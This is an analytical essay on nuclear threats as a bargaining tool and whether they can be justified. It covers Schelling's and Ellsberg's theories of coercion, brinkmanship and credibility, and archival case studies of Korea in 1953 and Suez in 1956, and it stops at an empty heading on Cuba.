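# Nuclear threats short of nuclear war: how they work as a bargaining tool and whether they can be justified

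## What counts as a nuclear threat

A nuclear threat is an attempt to change another state's behaviour by making it fear nuclear attack. Governments have made many such threats, but none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On 5 November 1956, while British, French and Israeli forces were fighting in Egypt, the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, to end the war. He asked what position Britain would be in if stronger countries attacked it with "rocket techniques" (*Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet*, Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956). Britain and France accepted a cease-fire by the next day.

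The timing suggests that the letter worked, but Washington was pressing the same governments that week, and the historian Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), credits President Eisenhower's economic and diplomatic threats with stopping the operation. It is also unclear whether the letter was permissible. Bulganin wanted an end to a war that the UN General Assembly had already told the attackers to stop, but if his hint worked, it did so through fear for people in London who had not chosen that war. Every nuclear threat raises the same two questions of whether it changes what the opponent does and whether it can be right to make it. Answering either one requires terms that keep the threat separate from the act threatened.

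### Brute force and the power to hurt

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he separates brute force from the power to hurt. An army that occupies a province or sinks a fleet uses brute force to take what it wants, and needs only to be stronger than whatever stands in its way. Hurting people gains nothing directly; burning a city, for example, does not capture territory. The power to hurt is useful only because people will do a great deal to avoid pain, and coercion uses the threat of harm to make someone do something or refrain from doing it. Schelling compares a tank with a car. The tank can push through a crossroads whatever anyone else wants, but the car's driver has to hope that the other driver wants to avoid damage, which doesn't work if the other vehicle is empty.

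Opposing military strengths cancel out because two countries cannot both overrun each other, but both can still devastate each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in this position when Schelling wrote. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Schelling's example is the American promise to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack. Killing a hundred million people would not stop an attack already under way, so the promise had value only before an attack and would already have failed if the government had to keep it.

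The same nuclear strike could be brute force or coercion. It would be brute force if it were meant to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, and coercion if it were meant to frighten the survivors into surrender. According to Schelling, the difference lies as often in the intent as in the weapon.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Coercion works by giving the target a choice, so the target has to believe that giving way will spare it the harm. "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only if it also means "stop and I won't". In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly defines a coercive threat as a punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target meets the demand. Without the demand and the assurance, it is a warning of harm to come. Pauly gives an example from 2003, when a reporter asked a senior American official what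 Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq. The official replied "Take a number", without saying what Iran could do to avoid being invaded too.

Threats and assurances undermine each other. Anything a government does to show that it will punish, such as moving forces, making public vows or tightening sanctions, also gives the target reason to suspect that punishment will come even if it complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma and traces the suspicion to reasonable worries. One punishment may depend on several demands, so meeting only one brings no relief. A second hostile state may punish the target even if the first is satisfied. A concession can also expose secrets that invite further demands.

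Pauly tests the idea on attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear programmes. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors, and he saw no reason to admit them. When American forces invaded Iraq and captured Saddam, Libya's Muammar Qaddafi asked for assurances rather than simply giving in. The United States and Britain then shared intelligence to show him that a confession would tell them little they did not already know, which helped to close the 2003 deal. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to overthrow Qaddafi, which probably made later assurances of this kind harder to believe.

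The coercers in these cases relied on sanctions and conventional attack, so the cases are indirect evidence about nuclear threats, but the same logic applies. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) apply it to every kind of coercion and argue that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Governments seem to neglect assurances. Pauly counted about thirteen threats for every assurance in the US national security strategies published since 1987.

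### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an opponent from starting something. English had no settled word for coercion meant to make an opponent act, stop or give something up, so Schelling proposed "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

Deterrence and compellence differ first in who has to act. A deterring state prepares its threat and waits, as if I parked my car across your road and left you to decide whether to collide. To compel me to move, you have to drive at me, fast enough that you can no longer stop but I can still get clear. Compellence therefore tends to begin with some actual harm. Biddle writes that the deterring state will punish *if* the opponent acts, while the compelling state usually punishes *until* it does. This suits a blockade, which hurts slowly and can end on any day, better than it suits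 a nuclear weapon. Schelling observes that a threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until the bomb is in the air, and by then the damage is done. One way around this problem is brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

The two kinds of threat also differ in timing. "If you cross this line we shoot" can stand for decades, and the side that drew the line hopes it will. "Get out" needs a deadline that leaves enough time to comply but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. On 5 November 1956, the Soviet Union made a nuclear hint and set a deadline, but in separate texts. Bulganin's letter to Eden hinted at rockets without setting a deadline. A Soviet draft resolution, which the UN Security Council refused to discuss, gave twelve hours to cease fire and three days to withdraw, but the help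 it proposed for Egypt consisted of ships, aircraft, military units and volunteers.

A compellent demand is also harder to make precise. A state told to stay where it is knows what to do, but a state told to go back may not know how far, or whether more demands will follow if it complies. A deterring state shows good faith each day that the other side stays put and nobody shoots, while a compelling state has to ask for trust before it can show that it will keep its word.

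It is hard to tell whether a deterrent threat worked, because when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and the opponent can always say that it never meant to attack. Schelling concedes that no one can be sure NATO deterred a Soviet conquest of Western Europe. Compliance with a compellent threat is visible. In 1962 the Soviet government could not pretend that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. That visibility makes giving way more humiliating and so less likely, but it also makes successes far easier to count. Weiss (2025), in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35 percent, though this figure covers coercion in general, not nuclear threats specifically. Calculating a comparable rate for deterrence would require knowing which attacks would have happened without the threat. Even when a retreat is visible, its cause can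 be disputed, as at Suez, where Britain faced threats from two directions.

Deterrence and compellence overlap in practice. Telling an opponent to stop something already under way sounds like deterrence, but it has the difficulties of compellence, because the opponent has to change course and the threatening side may have to start something to make that happen. Schelling describes the Cuban missile crisis as a shift from deterrence to compellence. American warnings against placing weapons on the island failed to deter, so President Kennedy had to compel. The naval blockade recovered some of the advantages of waiting, because once the ships were in position, Soviet captains had to decide whether to turn round or sail on.

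### From possession to use

Governments use nuclear weapons in many ways short of firing them, and most of these get called "threats". The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, reviewed the same period and found one that deserved to be treated as a serious threat of nuclear use. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Betts (1987), in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, used a looser test that includes any official suggestion that nuclear weapons may be used if a dispute does not end acceptably. By that standard, the number would be well above one. Anyone measuring how often nuclear threats succeed must first settle on a definition, because a count that includes every ominous remark will include many that nobody acted on.

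Possession is at the bottom of the range. Russia and the United States can launch missiles from silos and submarines within minutes, and without either having to say anything, any government thinking of attacking them must take that into account. Even the ability to build a bomb can serve as a threat. Iran's former president Hashemi Rafsanjani told a conference in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would "draw the proper conclusion".

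Nuclear signals go a step beyond possession. They are statements, alerts, deployments, tests and exercises meant to make nuclear use seem more likely, without firing a weapon at an enemy. The most common signal is the vague warning. Sixteen days before invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin remarked that Russia was one of the world's leading nuclear powers. In 2018, Donald Trump boasted that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's. A vague warning frightens people while leaving the speaker free to do nothing, and audiences often read into it a threat the speaker never spelled out. The online archive CVCE says that Bulganin's *Letter from Nikolai Bulganin to Guy Mollet on the Suez Crisis* (1956) gave notice that Moscow was prepared to use every modern form of destructive weapon. In the letter, Bulganin threatened force in general terms, but about those weapons he only asked the French prime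 minister what France's position would be if other states attacked it with them.

An explicit ultimatum states a demand, the nuclear punishment for refusing it, and usually a deadline. Such ultimatums are rare. To judge how grave a statement is, Perkovich would ask whether it comes from the person who can order a launch, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the state's losses are severe enough for its own doctrine to allow nuclear use, and whether the state must act soon.

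Signals can also be physical. In March 2022 France sent two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea, so that three of its four were out at once. It did not announce the move but expected Russia to notice. Pakistan test-fired nuclear-capable missiles during a crisis with India in May 2002, and the Indian foreign ministry dismissed the tests as "antics" for a domestic audience. An alert is harder to interpret than a test, because a government may raise one to frighten the opponent, to get ready to fire, or to protect its forces from being hit first. Perkovich suggests looking at whether the move is secret and hard to detect, and whether it involves the warheads themselves. A government that wants to frighten an opponent lets its preparations show, while one that intends to fire has every reason to hide them. Danger therefore does not rise steadily across the range of signals, and warheads quietly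 leaving storage would be more dangerous than a furious speech.

The last step short of war is the demonstration shot, a nuclear explosion that a state sets off over open sea or empty land during a crisis to show that it is willing to use nuclear weapons. This is still a signal. Nuclear use begins when a state detonates a weapon against an enemy's forces, territory or people, regardless of the size of the explosion or the number of dead. A small first strike is therefore nuclear use, even if it may also "send a message", as strategists sometimes put it. Calling it a signal obscures the fact that the state has carried out its threat.

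A tactical strike is nuclear use on or near a battlefield, while a strategic strike hits the enemy's homeland, cities or main nuclear forces. First use means using nuclear weapons before any other side in a conflict does, even in reply to a conventional attack. Under extended deterrence, a state makes nuclear threats to protect an ally, as the United States does for NATO members. The ally then fears both that its protector will desert it and that its protector will drag it into a nuclear war. The nuclear taboo is a norm that makes nuclear use seem unthinkable, not merely unwise. Governments can also invoke the taboo, as G20 leaders did in November 2022 when they declared both the use and the threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

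The two sides can disagree about who is threatening whom, because deterrence and compellence are both defined relative to a starting point that they may not share. In September 2022 Putin promised to defend Russia's "territorial integrity" with every available weapon, and a month later he said that Russia had only been hinting in response to Western statements. Andriy Yermak, then head of the Ukrainian president's office, published an article that called the same conduct nuclear blackmail. A warning to keep out of Crimea is deterrence if Crimea is Russian, but a demand that Ukraine give it up if it is occupied Ukrainian land. Schelling observed that once territory is in dispute and the fighting is fluid, holding it and recovering it call for much the same strategy. Each government can then honestly describe its own threats as defensive.

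## How a threat can work when carrying it out would be ruinous

When a threat fails, the government that made it must either punish the target or back off, and punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Slantchev (2014) makes this point in *National Security Strategy* by contrasting threats with promises, which burden their makers when they succeed rather than when they fail. If both sides have nuclear weapons, a government that carries out a failed threat could lose its own cities. The target knows this and may well decide that the threat is a bluff.

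Some threats are believable without any effort. Schelling says nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would fire missiles at Russia for the sake of France. Threats are harder to believe when the stakes matter less than national survival, as is usually the case in crises. Philosophers still argue about whether it could be rational to carry out such a threat once it has failed. Coercion can work whatever the answer, because the target only has to be afraid beforehand, and a little fear may be enough.

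### The critical risk

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a lecture in Boston on how to make a threat plausible enough to work. The printed version, Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity and models it as a game. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the target's choice or punish it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

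| Outcome | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target resists, threatener accepts | R = 0 | A = 0 |
| Target complies, threatener accepts | C = −20 | W = 20 |
| Target resists, threatener punishes | P = −1000 | Q = −1000 |

The fourth combination, punishing a target that has complied, drops out as long as the target trusts the threatener's assurance.

Suppose the target thinks that the threatener will punish resistance with probability r. Complying gives the target C for certain, while resisting gives it rP + (1 − r)R on average. Resisting is the better choice as long as

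rP + (1 − r)R > C,

which rearranges to

r < (R − C)/(R − P).

The fraction on the right is the target's critical risk, r*, the chance of punishment above which it prefers to comply. With the numbers in the table, r* = 20/1000, or 2 percent. A target that puts the chance of punishment at 1 percent should resist, and one that puts it at 3 percent should comply, even though it is 97 percent sure the threatener is bluffing.

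The formula also shows what makes a threat harder or easier to resist. If the demand is ten times as painful (C = −200), the critical risk rises to 20 percent, so a threat that could extract a small concession may be useless for a large one. If the punishment is ten times worse, the critical risk falls to 0.2 percent, but the threatener may gain little, because a punishment that also does more harm to the threatener is harder to believe. Doubts about the assurance make the threat easier to resist. If the target sees even a 1 percent chance of punishment after it complies, complying is worth −29.8 instead of −20, which raises the critical risk from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

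In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg explains that such payoffs represent a decision-maker's preferences among gambles. They therefore cannot be calculated by counting casualties. Payoffs of −20 for the concession and −1000 for catastrophe mean that a leader would accept up to a 2 percent chance of catastrophe to avoid the concession. Another leader of the same country might accept 10 percent, or none.

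The threatener has a critical risk as well. Suppose it binds itself completely to punish, and the target will resist with probability s. The threat is then worth (1 − s)W + sQ to the threatener, and letting the matter drop is worth A. It should go ahead only if

s < (W − A)/(W − Q),

which here is 20/1020, just under 2 percent. The threatener therefore has to be about 98 percent sure that the target will fold before it makes an irrevocable threat over a stake of this size.

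Ellsberg's 1960 paper uses the same arithmetic to show how a threat can backfire. Each superpower can wait or launch a surprise attack. The Soviet critical risk is the chance of an American attack above which Moscow would strike first rather than wait. It equals (N − F)/(N − S), where N is the value to Moscow of no war, F of striking first and S of being struck first. If N = 0, F = −50 and S = −100, Moscow waits as long as it thinks the chance of an American attack is below 50 percent. If the United States then puts missiles in Europe that are unprotected, fixed in place and slow to fire, few of them would survive a Soviet first strike, so F barely changes. But they would make an American first strike much stronger, so S falls, say to −500. The Soviet critical risk drops to 10 percent, and an ambiguous radar warning could be enough to push Moscow's estimate above that. Ellsberg preferred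 weapons such as missile submarines, which an attacker cannot easily destroy and which add little to a first strike.

### Giving up the choice

In the lecture Ellsberg named four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up forfeits that it loses by backing off, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. (Hitler, Ellsberg added, managed the last by being irrational.)

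The classic way to bind oneself is to burn the bridge behind one's own army. Slantchev works through an example in which two players can each escalate or hold back. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5, and if neither does, each gets 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers most reasonable, each player escalates one time in five, so both escalate 4 percent of the time, and each player averages −0.2. If one player visibly destroys its own option of holding back, the other can choose only between −1 and −5, so it takes −1 and the first player gets 1.

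This works only if the opponent sees the bridge burn and still has a bridge of its own. If both sides have cut off their retreat, each gets −5. Schelling says the aim is to leave the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase from accident law. He cites Xenophon, who put his Greek soldiers with their backs to a ravine but left his enemies an easy way to withdraw. One party can also commit another. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island off the Chinese mainland from which they could hardly have escaped under fire. Schelling thinks this committed the United States, as well as Chiang, to defending the island.

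With a forfeit, a country can still back down from its threat, but it loses something if it does. In his earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling gives the example of the Formosa Resolution, in which Congress authorised the president to defend Taiwan. The resolution made defending the island a matter of national honour, which the United States would lose by standing aside.

Automatic retaliation goes furthest, because it removes the human decision. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling doubts that Khrushchev had rockets that could reach America at the time. In October 1962, Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if anyone launched a single nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western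 Hemisphere. This contradicted the strategy of controlled and flexible responses that his defence secretary had announced less than six months earlier. Schelling still thinks the promise had some value, since merely announcing it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

A machine that retaliated by itself would be entirely credible and extremely dangerous. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a falling satellite, and full automation would turn every such error into a war. The US Air Force instead required an explicit order to attack for the bombers it kept in the air during the Cold War. In a crisis they flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and turned back if no order came. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether the people being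 threatened find automated retaliation more convincing. A government can also hand the decision to someone less reluctant to retaliate. Some Western strategists proposed giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, reasoning that Germans would hesitate less than Americans if Soviet forces were crossing Germany.

Tripwire forces work less drastically. American troops in Western Europe could not have beaten the Soviet army on the ground, but an invasion would have killed thousands of them, which the US government could hardly have ignored. The troops also made it difficult to seize territory a little at a time, because an attacker would have needed a large force to get past them, and that would have made its intentions clear. Slantchev judges that the arrangement discouraged Soviet probing in Europe but did not work the same way elsewhere. The claim about Europe is hard to prove,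 as is any claim that deterrence succeeded.

### Seeming irrational

In December 1958 an elderly woman put a glass of clear liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note. It said that the glass held acid and that she would throw it unless he filled a bag with money. As Tim Harford tells the story in *The art of blackmail* (2013), the teller could have reasoned that she had nothing to gain from throwing acid except a longer prison sentence. He paid. When police caught her at a later robbery, the glass contained tap water. Harford's explanation is that somebody who robs a bank in this way has already shown that she is a little out of the ordinary, and a small doubt about her good sense was enough. (It was also the bank's money, so the teller lost little by complying.)

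Governments have tried to exploit the same doubt. Another of Ellsberg's 1959 lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness", was about Hitler's strategic use of madness, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War*. The phrase "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled Nixon saying he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. By Haldeman's account, Nixon predicted that once they heard he could not be restrained, Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days begging for peace. Nixon later backed this up by secretly putting nuclear bombers on alert in October 1969.

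Nixon's attempt to seem irrational failed, and *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that this was because the other side saw a calculating man putting on an act. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, said in a 1994 interview that Hanoi had understood what Nixon wanted to show, but that American troops were leaving step by step, which left him with less force to back his threats. Thach was on the winning side and recalling events from 25 years earlier, and Hanoi might have refused to give way even if it had believed Nixon was irrational. Still, his account suggests a weakness in the method, since a leader's other conduct can give the act away.

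Even if a target believes a leader is mad, the threat may still fail, because the target has little reason to expect mercy from a madman if it complies. Schelling worried mainly that a government which has to look responsible in everything else "can hardly cultivate forever the appearance of impetuosity". He also saw an advantage in being an irrational target, since a threat cannot coerce someone who doesn't understand it. In the early 1950s, Western diplomats warned the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh that his obstinacy could ruin his country, and they could not tell whether he understood them.

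### Costly signals

A government that means its threat may try to prove it by doing something a bluffer would not. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), divides such actions into tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer some harm only if he backs down, for instance by making a public vow that voters will punish him for breaking. He sinks costs by spending money that he can't recover whatever happens later, for example on shipping an army across an ocean.

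Sinking costs helps an opponent tell serious governments from unserious ones. Suppose a deployment costs 10. A government that values the disputed stake at 20 might pay that to get it, but one that values it at 5 would not, so an opponent who sees the deployment can rule out the second kind. The money is spent whether or not the government fights, so it gives the government no new reason to fight. Tying hands does give it one, by making retreat worse for it than before. Many military moves both sink costs and tie hands to some degree. Pauly and McDermott cite work by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser that treats American nuclear weapons based in allied countries as a sunk cost that also adds some risk of accident or unauthorised use.

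Neither kind of signal fully solves the problem of making a nuclear threat credible. If a public vow raises the loss from backing down from 0 to 30, a leader who expects a loss of 1000 from carrying out the threat will still back down. Such signals can persuade an opponent that a government cares a great deal about an island or a city, but they can hardly persuade it that the government would deliberately choose its own destruction over losing face.

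### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of catastrophe rather than certain catastrophe. In the example above, a threat of certain punishment made sense only if the threatener was about 98 percent sure that the target would comply. If resistance instead brings a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk is still above the target's critical level of 2 percent, so the target should comply. But if the target resists anyway, the threatener's expected loss is 30 rather than 1000. With 20 to gain and 30 to lose, the threat is worth making if the threatener is more than 60 percent sure that the target will comply.

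The dilution has to come from somewhere, and a government can't very well announce that it will roll dice. Schelling pictured two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, since both would fall, but either can move closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance about on loose gravel. In a crisis this happens in stages:

1. One side takes a step, such as a blockade or an alert, that no one would call suicidal but that makes an uncontrolled slide into war slightly more likely.
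2. The other side now shares the risk and has to choose between giving way and staying in, perhaps with a risky step of its own.
3. If neither gives way, the danger continues or grows, and each side faces the same choice again.
4. The crisis ends when one of them finds the next stretch of risk too high, or when the disaster happens.

Brinkmanship can work without anyone ever having to decide on nuclear war. A government only has to stay in a dangerous situation a little longer, and it is quite believable that a determined one would.

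How long it is worth holding out depends on how likely the opponent seems to quit. With the same payoffs as before, a loss of 20 for conceding and 1000 for catastrophe, a government might consider holding out for one more day and then conceding. If that day carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, holding out is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 5 percent chance that the opponent will quit first. At a 1 percent risk, that chance has to be about 50 percent. At 2 percent, the critical risk, holding out gains nothing even if the opponent is certain to quit. The risks the government has already survived don't affect this calculation.

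The political scientist Robert Powell formalized this idea. His *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987; MAD stands for mutually assured destruction) models a crisis as a series of moves made with incomplete information. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) makes each state unsure of the other's resolve. The contest depends on this uncertainty. If both sides knew exactly how much risk the other would bear, the less resolved one would see that it was going to lose and would give way at once. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) treats the Cuban missile crisis as a contest of this kind, a game of chicken that unfolds over time with both sides making choices.

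### What follows for resolve and for arsenals

The side with more at stake has the higher critical risk and can tolerate more danger, which helps it in a crisis but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Powell's 1987 model shows that earlier analyses were too quick to conclude that it would. A government's actions depend on both its own resolve and its guess about its opponent's. A very determined government may back down early because it believes its opponent is even more determined, while a less determined one may stay in because it expects the other to back down. Misjudgements on both sides can carry a crisis further than either would have wanted.

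Brinkmanship also implies that once each side can destroy the other, the size of an arsenal should matter little, because more warheads would not make the disaster any worse. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees. He argues that a state with a superior arsenal could destroy many of the enemy's weapons before they were launched, and that it can run more risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. In the critical-risk formula, if superiority reduces the loss from 1000 to 700, the critical risk rises from 2 percent to about 2.9 percent. This is a small advantage compared with doubling the stake, which would raise the critical risk to 4 percent. Pauly and McDermott liken Kroenig's strategy to one climber trying to cut the rope before pushing the other off. The climber may fail to cut it, or the other may see the knife and act first.

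In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) observes that the military balance plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, "largely by assumption". Leaders in real crises have had to trade power against risk, because a bigger force is more likely to win the local fight but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. When Powell adds this trade-off to the model, the challenger uses less military power the more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) starts from the same idea. It models two states that would fight a conventional war over some asset but would never deliberately launch a nuclear strike for it. Their conventional forces affect both who would win and how likely nuclear war becomes. These models help explain why nuclear powers still spend heavily on tanks and ships, which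 models of a pure contest of nerves do not.

Brinkmanship may also describe only some crises. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, distinguish four kinds, according to whether either side has reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship fits crises in which neither side has reason to go first but leaders could lose control of escalation. If leaders have firm control, there is little of the risk that Schelling wanted them to manipulate. Bell and Macdonald think studies disagree about how much nuclear weapons affect the outcomes of crises, with findings ranging from no effect to a substantial one, partly because they mix these kinds of crisis together.

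### Where the chance comes from

Powell raised a serious problem for Schelling's theory in 1985. He argued that if both arsenals can survive a first strike, someone still decides at every stage whether to go on, and no rational leader would choose mutual destruction. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" was supposed to work without anyone acting irrationally. If Powell is right, it depends on the possibility that someone will, and if that is implausible, the threat creates no real risk of mutual destruction.

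The usual explanation is that a crisis can lead to nuclear war by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, several dangerous incidents occurred that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. A Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned to face south, gave false warnings of attack. Leaders can make such incidents more likely by raising alert levels, sending forces close to the enemy or loosening central control of the weapons. Schelling thought the purest real example of a threat based on this kind of risk was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft.

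But a weapon that went off by mistake would start a nuclear war only if someone answered it with another. The Soviet Union came closer than anyone else to building a system that would retaliate automatically. Without such a system, Pauly and McDermott argue, someone can always decline to retaliate, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both declined to escalate in 1962. They prefer to picture the cliff as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured, and still has to decide whether to climb back up or jump.

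They argue instead that the chance lies in that person and arises in three ways. An accident might cause a leader to overreact. Leaders may lose control of themselves through panic, rage or a misreading of the enemy. They may also lose control of others, such as officers with authority to fire or an adversary who makes its own decisions in a limited war. The threat can work if the opponent fears what a leader might do when humiliated, exhausted or bent on revenge, even if it doesn't believe the leader has coolly planned a nuclear war. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, appealed to this fear when he warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance". On this account, Nixon was wrong to fake such a danger, because normal human emotion already creates it.

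This answers much of Powell's objection, especially when combined with Ellsberg's arithmetic. If the target's critical risk is 2 percent, the threat can work even if leaders are usually rational, as long as one of them might act irrationally on one occasion. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Much of it comes from research on revenge, overconfidence and the hormonal effects of winning, or from episodes such as Alexander's siege of Tyre. None of it comes from leaders who ordered a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed enemy, because no leader has ever done so.

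It is also hard to predict from this account which leader will give way. Both leaders have emotions, so both should gain leverage from them, and Pauly and McDermott acknowledge that they do not model how the two sides interact. Some of the biases they describe would weaken brinkmanship. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may not feel the danger that is supposed to make them yield. They also tend to overestimate how unified the enemy is, so they may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The introduction to H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), a set of responses to the article, concludes that the success of brinkmanship depends on the character and state of mind of particular leaders. If so, a general theory can't predict much without information about who is in office and their current state of mind.

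### The limits of deduction

Everything above starts from assumed payoffs and works out what a sensible player would do. Schelling warned in 1960 that such results might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature, and that only later judgement could tell which. Ellsberg called his own framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He ended his blackmail lecture by conceding that payoffs and risks are subjective, so successful coercion is an art and can't be worked out by logic.

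The difficulty is worst with resolve, because nobody can observe it directly. If an analyst infers from a side's victory that it was more resolved, then "the more resolved side wins" is true by definition and explains nothing. The models alone are not enough to explain why Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. He may have done so because Kennedy seemed more willing to risk war, but the United States also had far more nuclear weapons and overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean. A respectable model supports each explanation, so choosing between them requires evidence of what the two leaders and their advisers believed at the time.

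## What the archives show about Cold War nuclear threats

Governments have released enough Cold War files to check what the targets of several famous nuclear threats knew and when they knew it. A threat worked only if it reached the target before the target made its decision, and if the target gave way at least partly because it believed the threat. Some threats often credited with success arrived after the target had already decided.

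### Korea, 1953

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the armistice talks in Korea had settled everything except the return of prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all prisoners returned, and the United States refused to send anyone back by force. The two sides signed an armistice that July, and no prisoner had to go home against his will. Eisenhower later told President Lyndon Johnson that he had sent a message to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, warning that the United States would use nuclear weapons against China if the war continued. He believed this warning had played a decisive part in ending the war.

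The State Department searched its files for the message and, as Read (1965) reported in *Threat of the Use of Nuclear Weapons Against China in Korean War*, found no support for the claim "in such specific terms", only messages that could conceivably have been taken that way. The main one came in a conversation in New Delhi on 21 May 1953 between Nehru and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Dulles (1953), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, recorded telling Nehru that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably make "a stronger rather than a lesser military exertion", which might extend the area of conflict. He assumed that Nehru would pass this on to the Chinese, but he recorded no mention of nuclear weapons. Nehru returned to the subject the next day and, according to Dulles, urged the Americans to withdraw some of their armistice proposals.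 Dulles let the topic of intensified operations drop.

A week later the American ambassador in Moscow told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that rejecting the latest American proposals would create a situation Washington was earnestly trying to avoid. His instructions were not to hint at any threat. On 3 June Molotov replied that the path to an armistice had been mapped out.

The Communist side had changed course two months before all this, though an anxious reader in Beijing could have found a nuclear threat in it. Stalin died on 5 March. On 19 March the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) resolved that continuing the existing line on the war would be wrong. It approved letters advising Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung to accept an American offer to exchange sick and wounded prisoners, and then to propose handing prisoners who refused to go home to a neutral country. The second proposal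 was most of the concession Washington wanted. The Communist commanders' favourable reply on the sick and wounded came out on 28 March, as Molotov (1953) noted three days later in *Statement of Molotov, Minister of Foreign Affairs on the Korean Question*.

Moscow had some fear of a wider war. The resolution accused the United States of being ready to broaden the conflict, but it said the Soviet government should regard this as it always had, and it did not mention nuclear weapons. The war was also expensive. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, puts its cost at nearly a third of China's budget. The decision came before Dulles's warning, so the warning can't have caused it, though it may have hurried the last details along.

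### Suez, 1956

Bulganin's letters demanding an end to the attack on Egypt arrived in time, the day before the cease-fire, but the British and French governments had little reason to believe them. Downes and Glaser (2024) point out in *Compelling with the Bomb* that Moscow had stayed out of the Suez crisis while it crushed the Hungarian uprising, and that it had much less at stake than the countries it was threatening. It also lacked the nuclear forces to hit them. Historians who have worked in the Soviet records confirm that the letters were a bluff.

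Eden and his colleagues do not seem to have been very worried. Britain also had its own bomb, and *Beyond Emboldenment* argues that having a deliverable weapon from 1955 made the country more steadfast when challenged, most dramatically at Suez. Almost all historians share Biddle's view that American pressure ended the operation.

The case also shows that whether a threat counts as a success can depend on how scholars score the outcome. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann use a dataset that counts Suez as one of ten successful compellent threats by nuclear powers, because Britain and France did what Moscow had demanded. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because Britain and France did so for another reason.

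### Cuba, 1962

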